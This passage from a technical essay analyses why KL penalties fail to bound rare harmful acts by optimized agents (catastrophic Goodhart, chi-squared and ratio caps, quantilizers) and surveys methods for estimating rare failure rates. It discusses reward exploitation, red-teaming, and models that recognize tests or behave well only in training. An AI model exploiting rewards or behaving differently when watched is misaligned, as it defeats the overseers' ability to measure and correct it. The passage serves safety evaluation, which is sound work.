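Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the KL divergence is small, the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference. "Catastrophic" here means that the intended improvement is lost completely, and the policy need not do any damage.

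The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, which may include the harm caused by mistakes. If the worst human mistakes are vastly more harmful than ordinary ones, some policy with a tiny KL divergence will cause very large average harm. This is true even if the proxy doesn't favor those mistakes, but if it does, training can push the policy toward them.

The theorem's version for language models assumes that the model's choice of tokens is the only source of chance and that the reward depends only on the finished text. These assumptions fit a chatbot reply better than an office task, in which colleagues answer emails unpredictably. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a good guide when the rewards reach large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well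 up to that maximum.

### Light tails and independent error

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls to zero. With light tails, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high true value combined with a fairly large error, whereas with heavy tails it is more likely to come from one extreme error.

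They found a similar contrast for a method that picks at random among responses above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of the reference, whereas if the tail is very light, the average true value keeps growing. A quantilizer that keeps only a tiny top fraction of responses can therefore move far from the reference without improving the average true value.

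Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions that seem reasonable can fail. In one example, the true value follows a normal distribution, and responses of middling quality get a large random error while all others get none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses, because only those can have a large error. The true value of the selected responses therefore levels off as the developer becomes more selective.

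### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's texts. For Starling on random tokens, the plots were consistent with either kind of tail.

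Random samples seldom include the most extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best they found scored about 2.2, but the chat model's probability of writing it was around e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Keeping only the chat model's better responses would raise it far more at the same divergence.

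This result shows that a KL budget can tightly limit gibberish that only a computer search would find. A budget of 0.1 nats would allow that sequence in at most about one response in 13,000, because such strings are so improbable that even the logarithms of their probabilities are large in magnitude. The budget limits record deletion much less, because people occasionally delete records. Even for an act with a probability of one in a million, that magnitude is only 13.8.

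The measurements are reassuring about those two reward models but are weaker evidence about others, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and both models are small by current standards. The error in a light-tailed reward can also still do harm. Language models get worse when developers optimize such rewards too hard, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to a dependence between error and true value.

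### Which policies training finds

The theorem proves that policies with high rewards and no real improvement exist, but not that training will find one. With a heavy-tailed reward and an ordinary KL penalty, the net score has no maximum, so many policies can score arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to shrink the divergence to zero. If both increase, the true value might increase too.

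They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep it near a target. An improvement budget imposes such a cap. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the KL divergence reaches the cap, the system can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its normal responses. When each exploit already earns a huge reward, the system sacrifices less reward by lowering quality than by exploiting less often. The argument is informal, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

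Training may also never sample a one-in-a-million act such as a deletion, and so never reinforce it. But a proxy that penalizes overdue entries might first reward closing files early, then clearing whole folders, and each of these behaviors could make deletions more common. Training would reinforce deletions once they appeared often enough in the samples.

Guarantees for KL-penalized training don't yet resolve this problem. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds how far such training falls short when the reward model is imperfect, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

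### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence averages the log of the likelihood ratio over the improved policy's behavior. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. This equals the average squared ratio under the reference, minus one, because the improved policy's probability for any action is the reference probability times the ratio.

For Policy A, the two averages are

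- KL: 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.08
- Chi-squared: 0.01 · 10,000 + 0.99 · 0.99 − 1 = 100

Taking the log reduces the deletions' ratio from 10,000 to 9.2 before the 1% weight applies. Without the log, the deletions dominate the result. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the KL penalty on an act grows linearly with its log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

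Chi-squared divergence also obeys the data-processing inequality. For an event and its absence, it equals (q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). If χ² is the divergence between trajectories, then

q ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

With a chi-squared budget of 9, the policy can cause an event in at most 0.3% of tasks if people cause it once in a million tasks, and in at most 0.0095% if people cause it once in a billion. The limit falls 32-fold when the human rate falls a thousandfold. Under a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the same change lowers the limit by less than half. But 0.3% is still 3,000 times the human rate, and the multiple allowed grows as the event gets rarer.

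The chi-squared divergence also limits how much any average can change. The two policies' average rewards can differ by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. A fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence therefore rules out catastrophic Goodhart whenever that standard deviation is finite. In the example with a threshold of a million, the policy's KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 100 million.

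Laidlaw and colleagues used this to relate a proxy to the true reward. Measure the gain in each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, and let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. They proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

where χ² compares occupancy measures. If the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true reward is certain to improve once the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 100, the proxy gain has to exceed 6. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate of the correlation, though, and a few rare acts with extreme rewards can change that correlation a great deal.

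Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also arrived at chi-squared divergence, but through a different problem: models that learn from a fixed set of human preferences. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop such a model from exploiting errors in the reward it has learned. Their analysis relies on the average likelihood ratio under the improved policy, which equals χ² + 1 and measures how well the reference's data cover what the new policy does.

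For example, suppose a developer measures a reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference. The average size of the error under the improved policy is then at most √(χ² + 1) times that value. This factor is 10 for Policy A and 3.2 for Policy C, which uses the top tenth of human trajectories. Policy C has the larger KL divergence, but the reward model's average error has a tighter limit under Policy C than under Policy A.

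### Between KL divergence and a ratio cap

The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that weigh large likelihood ratios more heavily as their order increases. KL divergence is the member of order 1, and the member of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As the order rises to infinity, the divergence approaches the log of the largest ratio.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show why it matters whether the order is above 1. One of their examples amounts to a policy that uses best-of-n sampling in a fraction 1/ln n of tasks and samples normally in the rest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n, so the mixture stays within 1 nat for every n. If a reward is heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability e^(−√x), the best of n draws averages roughly (ln n)², and the mixture's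 average reward grows roughly in proportion to ln n. A developer could therefore keep increasing the average reward by raising n without ever exceeding a KL limit of 1 nat.

For rewards with tails of this kind, Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward. The limit on the divergence excludes the mixture at large n, because the mixture's largest likelihood ratio grows in proportion to n/ln n.

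They also derived the highest-scoring policy under each limit. With an order of 2, the policy drops every response below a threshold score and gives each of the others a likelihood ratio proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A response 10 points above the threshold gets a ratio 10 times as large as one 1 point above. Under exponential reweighting with a temperature of 1, the same 9-point difference multiplies the ratio by about 8,100. As the order goes to infinity, the policy becomes a quantilizer, which gives every response above the threshold the same ratio, however high its score.

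### Ratio caps and quantilizers

A *ratio cap* of B means that no trajectory becomes more than B times as likely as under the reference. Adding up the trajectories in which an event happens gives

q ≤ B · p

With a cap of 10, the policy can cause any event at most ten times as often as people do. An event that people cause once in a million tasks can therefore happen at most ten times in a million, even if the developer doesn't know what the event is. A cap of B also limits the KL divergence to ln B and the chi-squared divergence to B − 1. The reverse doesn't hold, as Policy A's small KL divergence shows.

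Jessica Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers rests on the same reasoning, and it holds for any policy with a ratio cap. If the cap is B, the average of any nonnegative cost is at most B times the human average. If a deletion costs $1 million, deletions cost an average of $1 per task for humans, at most $10 under Policy C, and $10,000 under Policy A.

According to MIRI, quantilization is the best strategy among those that satisfy this guarantee. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must hold for a cost that falls on a single trajectory, so no trajectory can become more than B times as likely as it is under human behavior. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to a ratio cap. To get the highest average score under the cap, a policy should give the best trajectory B times its human probability, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The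 resulting policy chooses at random from the top 1/B of human behavior, as Policy C does with a cap of 10.

The cap has to apply to the whole task, because small increases at each token multiply over a long trajectory. Capping each decision separately has the same problem. Suppose people delete the original of a record in 1% of tasks and the backup in 1%, independently, so they delete both in 0.01%. An agent with a cap of 10 on each decision could delete each copy in 10% of tasks and both in 1%, which is 100 times the human rate. If the harm from each deletion added up, the total would grow only tenfold, but it can grow much more when the harm depends on a combination of acts. This is one reason MIRI warns that quantilizers can do poorly when a situation repeats.

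MIRI also warns that a cap only limits harm to a multiple of the harm people already do, so it gives little protection if ordinary acts often turn out very badly.

Developers can also impose a cap on a policy they have already trained. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy and an optimized one. They cap each of the optimized policy's probabilities at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the results to sum to one. Here β is a ratio limit, not a penalty weight. With a limit of 10, this would cut Policy A's deletions from 10,000 to 10.1 per million tasks and leave the rest of its behavior almost unchanged.

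The extra 0.1 comes from the rescaling, which can push the final ratio above the limit. This effect is tiny for Policy A, which overlaps almost completely with the human reference. It could be enormous for Policy B, whose style makes almost every transcript far more likely under one policy than under the other. Someone who wants a strict cap has to check the ratio after rescaling.

Prinster and colleagues choose the limit by reweighting recorded outcomes from the safe policy, which gives an estimate of the harm at each value of β. They start with the most cautious value and raise it until the estimate, plus a safety margin, reaches the user's chosen risk level. In a test of designing token sequences under hidden constraints, more than 80% of the optimized policy's samples eventually broke the constraints. The method kept that rate near the chosen level, and moderate limits led to slightly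 better designs, probably by wasting fewer attempts. These failures were common in the records, but reweighting can't reveal a harm that never occurs there.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference. If no two responses have the same score and each is improbable, a response that scores better than a fraction u of the reference's responses becomes about n · u^(n−1) times as likely. With 16 draws, this ratio is about 16 for the best response, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median.

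Averaging the log of the ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats for 16 draws. Many papers have treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely drafts, for example, best-of-n can never diverge from the reference by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws hardly ever include the same response twice, which is normally true of long texts.

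The chi-squared divergence has a similar upper bound of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which follows from a result by Zhang and colleagues. For n = 16 draws, the bound is 7.26.

The next table compares best-of-16 with the two office agents. The figures in parentheses are the highest number of deletions per million tasks consistent with each value, assuming people cause one deletion per million.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy C | Best-of-16, at most |
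|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.08 (10,000) | 2.3 (203,000) | 1.84 (165,000) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 (10,000) | 9 (3,000) | 7.26 (2,700) |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 10,000 (10,000) | 10 (10) | 16 (16) |

Policy A is by far the closest to human behavior by KL divergence, but by far the most distant by the other two measures. The order of Policy C and best-of-16 also depends on the measure. Best-of-16 has the smaller KL and chi-squared divergences because it favors better responses gradually instead of discarding everything below a cutoff, but it raises the probability of the very best responses more than Policy C does. If a deletion gets the highest score, best-of-16 is the riskier of the two.

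We therefore can't call a policy safe just because its KL divergence is small, or dangerous just because it is 2 nats. For quantilizers and best-of-n sampling, the ratio cap follows from how the method selects responses, so it holds even for acts that never appear in a test. For an arbitrary trained policy, the developer would have to find the largest ratio among all possible trajectories, and a sample may easily miss it.

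Ratio caps also rule out much harmless behavior. Policy B differs from people only in style, but its log-ratio averages 100 over a task, so its largest likelihood ratio is at least e¹⁰⁰ and its chi-squared divergence is at least e¹⁰⁰ − 1. A cap of 10, or even a billion, would forbid its greetings and sentence lengths, although it deletes records no more often than people do. The developer could let Policy B through by applying the cap only to a list of outcomes, such as deletions and payments, but the cap would then not cover acts the developer forgot to list.

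## Estimating how often rare events occur

The most direct way to compare people and an improved policy is to choose a harmful event, find the share of tasks in which each causes it, and divide one share by the other. For Policy A and record deletion, the ratio is 10,000. But this method requires a great many tasks when the event is rare.

### Defining the event

The definition of a rare event should apply in the same way whoever did the task. "Harmful deletion" leaves too much to opinion. A better definition counts cases where a record present at the start of the task is missing from both the database and the backups at the end, and nobody asked for its removal. A program can check whether the record is missing, for clerks and agents alike, without relying on their own accounts.

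The measured rate also depends on the unit. One deletion per million tasks is one per 10 billion tokens if each task is 10,000 tokens long. If an agent splits each job into ten short tasks, its deletion rate per task falls tenfold even though it deletes just as many records. A rate per job or per record handled avoids this problem.

### The rule of three

If an event happens independently in each task with probability r, the chance that n tasks contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After n tasks without an event, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At this confidence level, 300 tasks without an event exclude only rates above about 1%, and excluding a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such tasks.

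The table gives the chance of seeing at least one deletion in tests of various sizes, assuming Policy C has its worst possible rate of ten in a million.

| Tasks | Upper bound if none has a deletion | Policy A | Policy C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 26% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

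Counting events over 300 tasks is usually enough to detect Policy A. Confirming that an agent's rate is no more than ten times the human rate takes 300,000 tasks, and even an agent that exactly matches people would fail that test 26% of the time by deleting something. One event raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

A report of zero failures therefore means little without the number of trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate as high as one in 930.

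Self-driving cars raised the same problem a decade ago. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

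The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume no deaths. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the roads.

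*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The objection is fair, but taking prior confidence into account doesn't make very low rates much easier to rule out. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that an agent deletes records at the human rate and sees a 10% chance that it deletes them in 1% of tasks. After 300 tasks without a deletion, that 10% falls to 0.5%. If the feared rate is one in 10,000 instead, the same 300 tasks lower the 10% only to 9.7%. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

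### Importance sampling

A developer can avoid waiting for a rare event by sampling from a different model that causes it often, then correcting for the difference. This is *importance sampling*, and the substitute model is the *proposal*. With π for the improved policy and g for the proposal, the estimate is

rate ≈ average over g's trajectories of [event] · π(trajectory) / g(trajectory)

where the bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The ratio is the same kind of likelihood ratio that measures departure from people, but here it compares the policy with a deliberately worse copy.

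Suppose an agent deletes records in ten tasks per million, and a proposal deletes them in half of its tasks while keeping the relative probabilities of the different ways of deleting them. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. About 50 of 100 samples from the proposal contain a deletion. Counting the other samples as zero, the average weight is about 0.00001, with a relative standard error of 10%. Counting deletions directly would take 10 million of the agent's tasks to reach the same precision.

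Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs, such as strings of Python code fragments, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so direct counting would find almost nothing.

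Here chance enters through the input, so the proposal is a distribution of inputs. One of the two importance-sampling methods treats each position in the input separately:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the score of the target token.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by the exponential of its estimated effect divided by a temperature, and rescale.
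4. Compute the weighted estimate for each batch, repeat, and average the estimates.

Step 3 is exponential reweighting, the same formula that turns an imitator into an improved policy. The other method changes one input token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favors high scores for the target. It can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods beat direct sampling, but this one did better on the larger models, while the position-by-position method did better on the smaller ones.

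Both methods can also return an estimate of zero, because there is nothing to reweight if the search never finds an input that triggers the target token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest targets. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly to deal with the zeros. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice, so the published accuracy somewhat overstates how well the methods would perform.

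### Proposals for rare outputs

An office agent's own choices are random too, so the same request can end well a thousand times and badly once. Testing a single answer per request can therefore miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always picked its most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

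The proposal is the same model with a *steering vector* added to its internal activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations on unsafe and safe examples. To stay close to the original model, the proposal can mix in that model's token probabilities, or steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. However, the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, which would contain about one harmful answer at that probability. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides the least evidence about the rarest failures.

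In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to cause the event and use the copy as the proposal. The event almost never happens at first, so training rewards something related that can be measured using the model's probabilities. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, training could reward issuing a delete command, with or without the permissions. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.

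The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting with the most reliable reference values, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Estimates this crude would still be accurate enough to distinguish Policy A from people.

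A third approach needs no proposal model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically pause and shift their sampling budget toward unfinished texts that seem more likely to reach the event, based on the model's internal representations.

### How importance sampling can come out far too low

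The estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every form of the event, and useful only if it produces the common forms often. Yang and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, as

(1 − r + χ²) / (r · N)

where N is the number of samples, r is the share of them in which the event happens, and χ² is a chi-squared divergence. It compares how the original model and the proposal divide their probability among the different forms of the event.

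In the earlier example χ² was zero. Now suppose that a cleanup script makes nine-tenths of the agent's deletions. The proposal runs that script in only one task in 10,000 and deletes records in other ways in half of its tasks. A sample of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no script deletions. In that case the estimate is one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, but its apparent standard error is only 3% of the estimate because the deletions in the sample have similar weights. In most of the remaining cases the script appears once, with a huge weight, and the estimate is about nine times the true rate. The true standard error is nearly three times the true rate.

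Yang and colleagues found in a toy example that most samples severely underestimate χ², because the forms missing from the sample contribute most of it. The error can't be detected from the sample alone. During training, they therefore penalize a KL divergence, which can be estimated much more reliably from a sample, but they acknowledge that this penalty cannot recover forms the training signal misses.

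Reichherzer and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice. They studied code-writing models with safety training that made insecure code rare, such as a password comparison whose running time leaks information. Their method, ALE, needs the model from before the safety training, M, and the model after it, N. For each next token it forms the distribution

p_α ∝ p_M · (p_M / p_N)^α

At α = −1 this is the safe model, and at α = 0 it is the earlier one. Increasing α above 0 moves it past the earlier model, further from the safe one, until failures become common. If training had made the failure more common, as with an agent whose proxy reward favors deletions, we would have to extrapolate past the trained model instead.

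ALE first scans several values of α without checking any output for failures, and uses the KL divergence from M to guess where the log of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. It then draws about 1,000 outputs at one such value and counts the failures. Because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, ALE can estimate the slope of its log by averaging the slopes of the log-probabilities of the failures in the sample. Extending the line back to α = −1 gives an estimate of the safe model's failure rate.

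In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at α = 4.5. Going back 5.5 units with a slope of 1.5 would give a rate of about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.3 would give three times that rate, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a great deal.

Even so, 37 of 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Reweighting the same outputs by importance sampling was often more accurate when the outputs included nearly all of the ways the safe model fails. When the outputs included none of those ways, one importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low and another 11 times too high. Extrapolation was within a third of the direct count in both cases, although it was 8 times too low in another. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one 8-billion-parameter model.

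Their experiments also include a case where KL divergence tracks a rare event. Across six versions of the model, the failure rate followed nearly the same curve against the divergence over about four orders of magnitude. The model, prompt and failure were the same in each case, and the answers were short, so much of the change concerned that failure. Over a whole office task, changes in style would hide the relationship.

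### Activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the probability of a rare output without producing it. A language model's last step converts a list of numbers, its final *activations*, into a score for every token. Their better extrapolation method collects these lists from 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each list into two uncorrelated parts that both help determine the target token's score. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the target token.

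The method treats uncorrelated parts as if they were independent, which they may not be. If an event needs two conditions that each occur once in a thousand inputs, independence gives a rate of one in a million. If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a thousand and the estimate is a thousand times too low. On Wu and Hilton's task, however, Parulekar and Liu found that the method's errors on rare events were mostly overestimates. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

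Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, discards those with the lowest scores for the target, copies the survivors, alters the copies slightly and repeats. If half survive each round and the target appears after 20 rounds, the estimate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The alterations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate is too low if that distribution gives too little probability to the activations that produce the target. The method had less bias than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation and usually beat it when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a developer checking for disasters might reasonably prefer.

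The case for extrapolation is strongest when it is practically impossible to find an input that causes the rare event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

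Another kind of extrapolation starts from the requests most likely to produce harmful behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behavior. Even a test with no failures yields a range of these probabilities, and the largest tend to grow predictably with the number of requests.

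The method takes these steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in the test, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each find the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the log of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the worst of n requests in deployment.

The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maximums, which engineers use to study rare extremes such as floods. The line implies that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from 6 to 4. Reaching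 100,000 requests takes two more tenfold increases, so the forecast exponent is about 1.8, which is a probability of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for harmful chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. That probability is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. Importance sampling could estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues used it to make similar forecasts.

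A harmful answer can be likely across many requests even when no single request is likely to produce one. If 500,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3%.

The forecast can be far too low when the test is too small to include rare types of request that cause failures. If one request in 50,000 belongs to a type that causes failures half the time, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly include none of that type, so the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Those ten scores also vary considerably between test sets. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas a popular system may handle billions.

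### Directed search

Developers also look for failures on purpose, a practice known as *red-teaming*. They may write hostile requests, have another model write them, or use gradients to find text that triggers a failure. A successful search proves that a failure is possible but does not show how often it happens. If a search finds a request that makes the agent delete records half the time, and that request arises in one task in 10 million, it causes one deletion per 20 million tasks. This is a lower bound on the overall deletion rate, because the search may have missed other requests that cause deletions.

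Estimating a rate of zero because a search found no failures can be badly wrong. Jones and colleagues note that a search can look in the wrong place or get stuck before finding the best attack. Searches that take one answer per request also miss requests that fail once in a thousand answers, and such requests are common, according to Angell and colleagues. Wu and Hilton point out that any search becomes an importance-sampling method if the developer can compute how likely each input is in ordinary use and under the search, but the estimate still depends on what the search can find.

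### The human rate and the list of events

The human rate used for comparison is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock give three reasons for driving. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Drivers fail to report many accidents, by one estimate 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

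If humans make one deletion in a million office tasks and an agent makes ten in a million, the estimated ratio of the agent's deletion rate to the human rate is 10. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 430. More agent tests would narrow it only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the single human deletion. Unreported human deletions would also inflate the ratio, since the agent's logs record everything.

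A count covers only the events on the developer's list. Tests for deleted records, for example, won't detect an agent that occasionally emails the payroll to a customer. Adding events to the list doesn't require running more tasks. If none of a hundred listed events happens in n tasks, their combined rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, the same bound as for one event. The extra work is thinking of the events and writing checks for them.

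### Grader error

Programs can check whether a record is missing, but other events need judgment, and developers often use a language model as the grader. If the true rate is r, the grader catches a share s of real events and wrongly flags a share f of ordinary tasks, the measured rate is

f + (s − f) · r

When r is much smaller than f, most flagged tasks are false alarms. A grader that catches every deletion but wrongly flags one ordinary task in 1,000 would flag about 1,001 of a million human tasks and 1,010 of a million tasks by Policy C at its worst. The deletion rates differ tenfold, but the counts differ by only 9, and chance alone typically moves each count by about 32. Subtracting the false alarms would require knowing f to within a few parts per million. It is more practical for people to read all the flagged transcripts, which number only about a thousand per million tasks.

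False alarms distort importance sampling even more. In the earlier example, half of the tasks drawn from the proposal contained deletions and had a weight of 0.00002, while ordinary tasks had a weight of about 2. One false alarm on an ordinary task therefore counts as much as 100,000 real deletions. Missed events usually matter less, because a grader that misses half of them at random only halves the estimated rate. But Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that its grader fails to detect, in which case the misses would not be random.

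### Deployment inputs and recognized tests

Every estimate so far describes the inputs in the test. If an agent deletes records in 10% of tasks where the disk is full, and the disk is full in one test task in 10,000, the measured rate is one in 100,000. In an office where the disk is full in one task in 100, the same agent would delete records in one task in 1,000.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the rewordings to defeat safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests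 come from the same distribution, and suggest updating the forecasts with requests from actual use.

A model might also recognize a test and behave better in it. If it recognizes a share t of test tasks and never causes the event in those, the measured rate is 1 − t times the rate in ordinary work. With t at 90%, 300,000 tasks without the event count as only 30,000, and the upper bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, even an unlimited number of such tasks gives no bound. Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because the weights correct the estimate back to the model's behavior in the test. People may also be more careful when observed, so the human count should come from ordinary work.

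Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only during training. They suggest constructing a very broad distribution that gives at least a small probability to any input the model could meet in deployment, then estimating the probability of a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Their experiments covered single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, so applying the idea to a 10,000-token office task would require much better estimators.

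## When a learned imitator stands in for humans

Counting events compares an improved policy with people directly. Nearly every published KL divergence or likelihood ratio compares it with an imitator instead, so the figure limits the distance from people only as well as the imitator matches them. For any single act,

policy / people = (policy / imitator) × (imitator / people)

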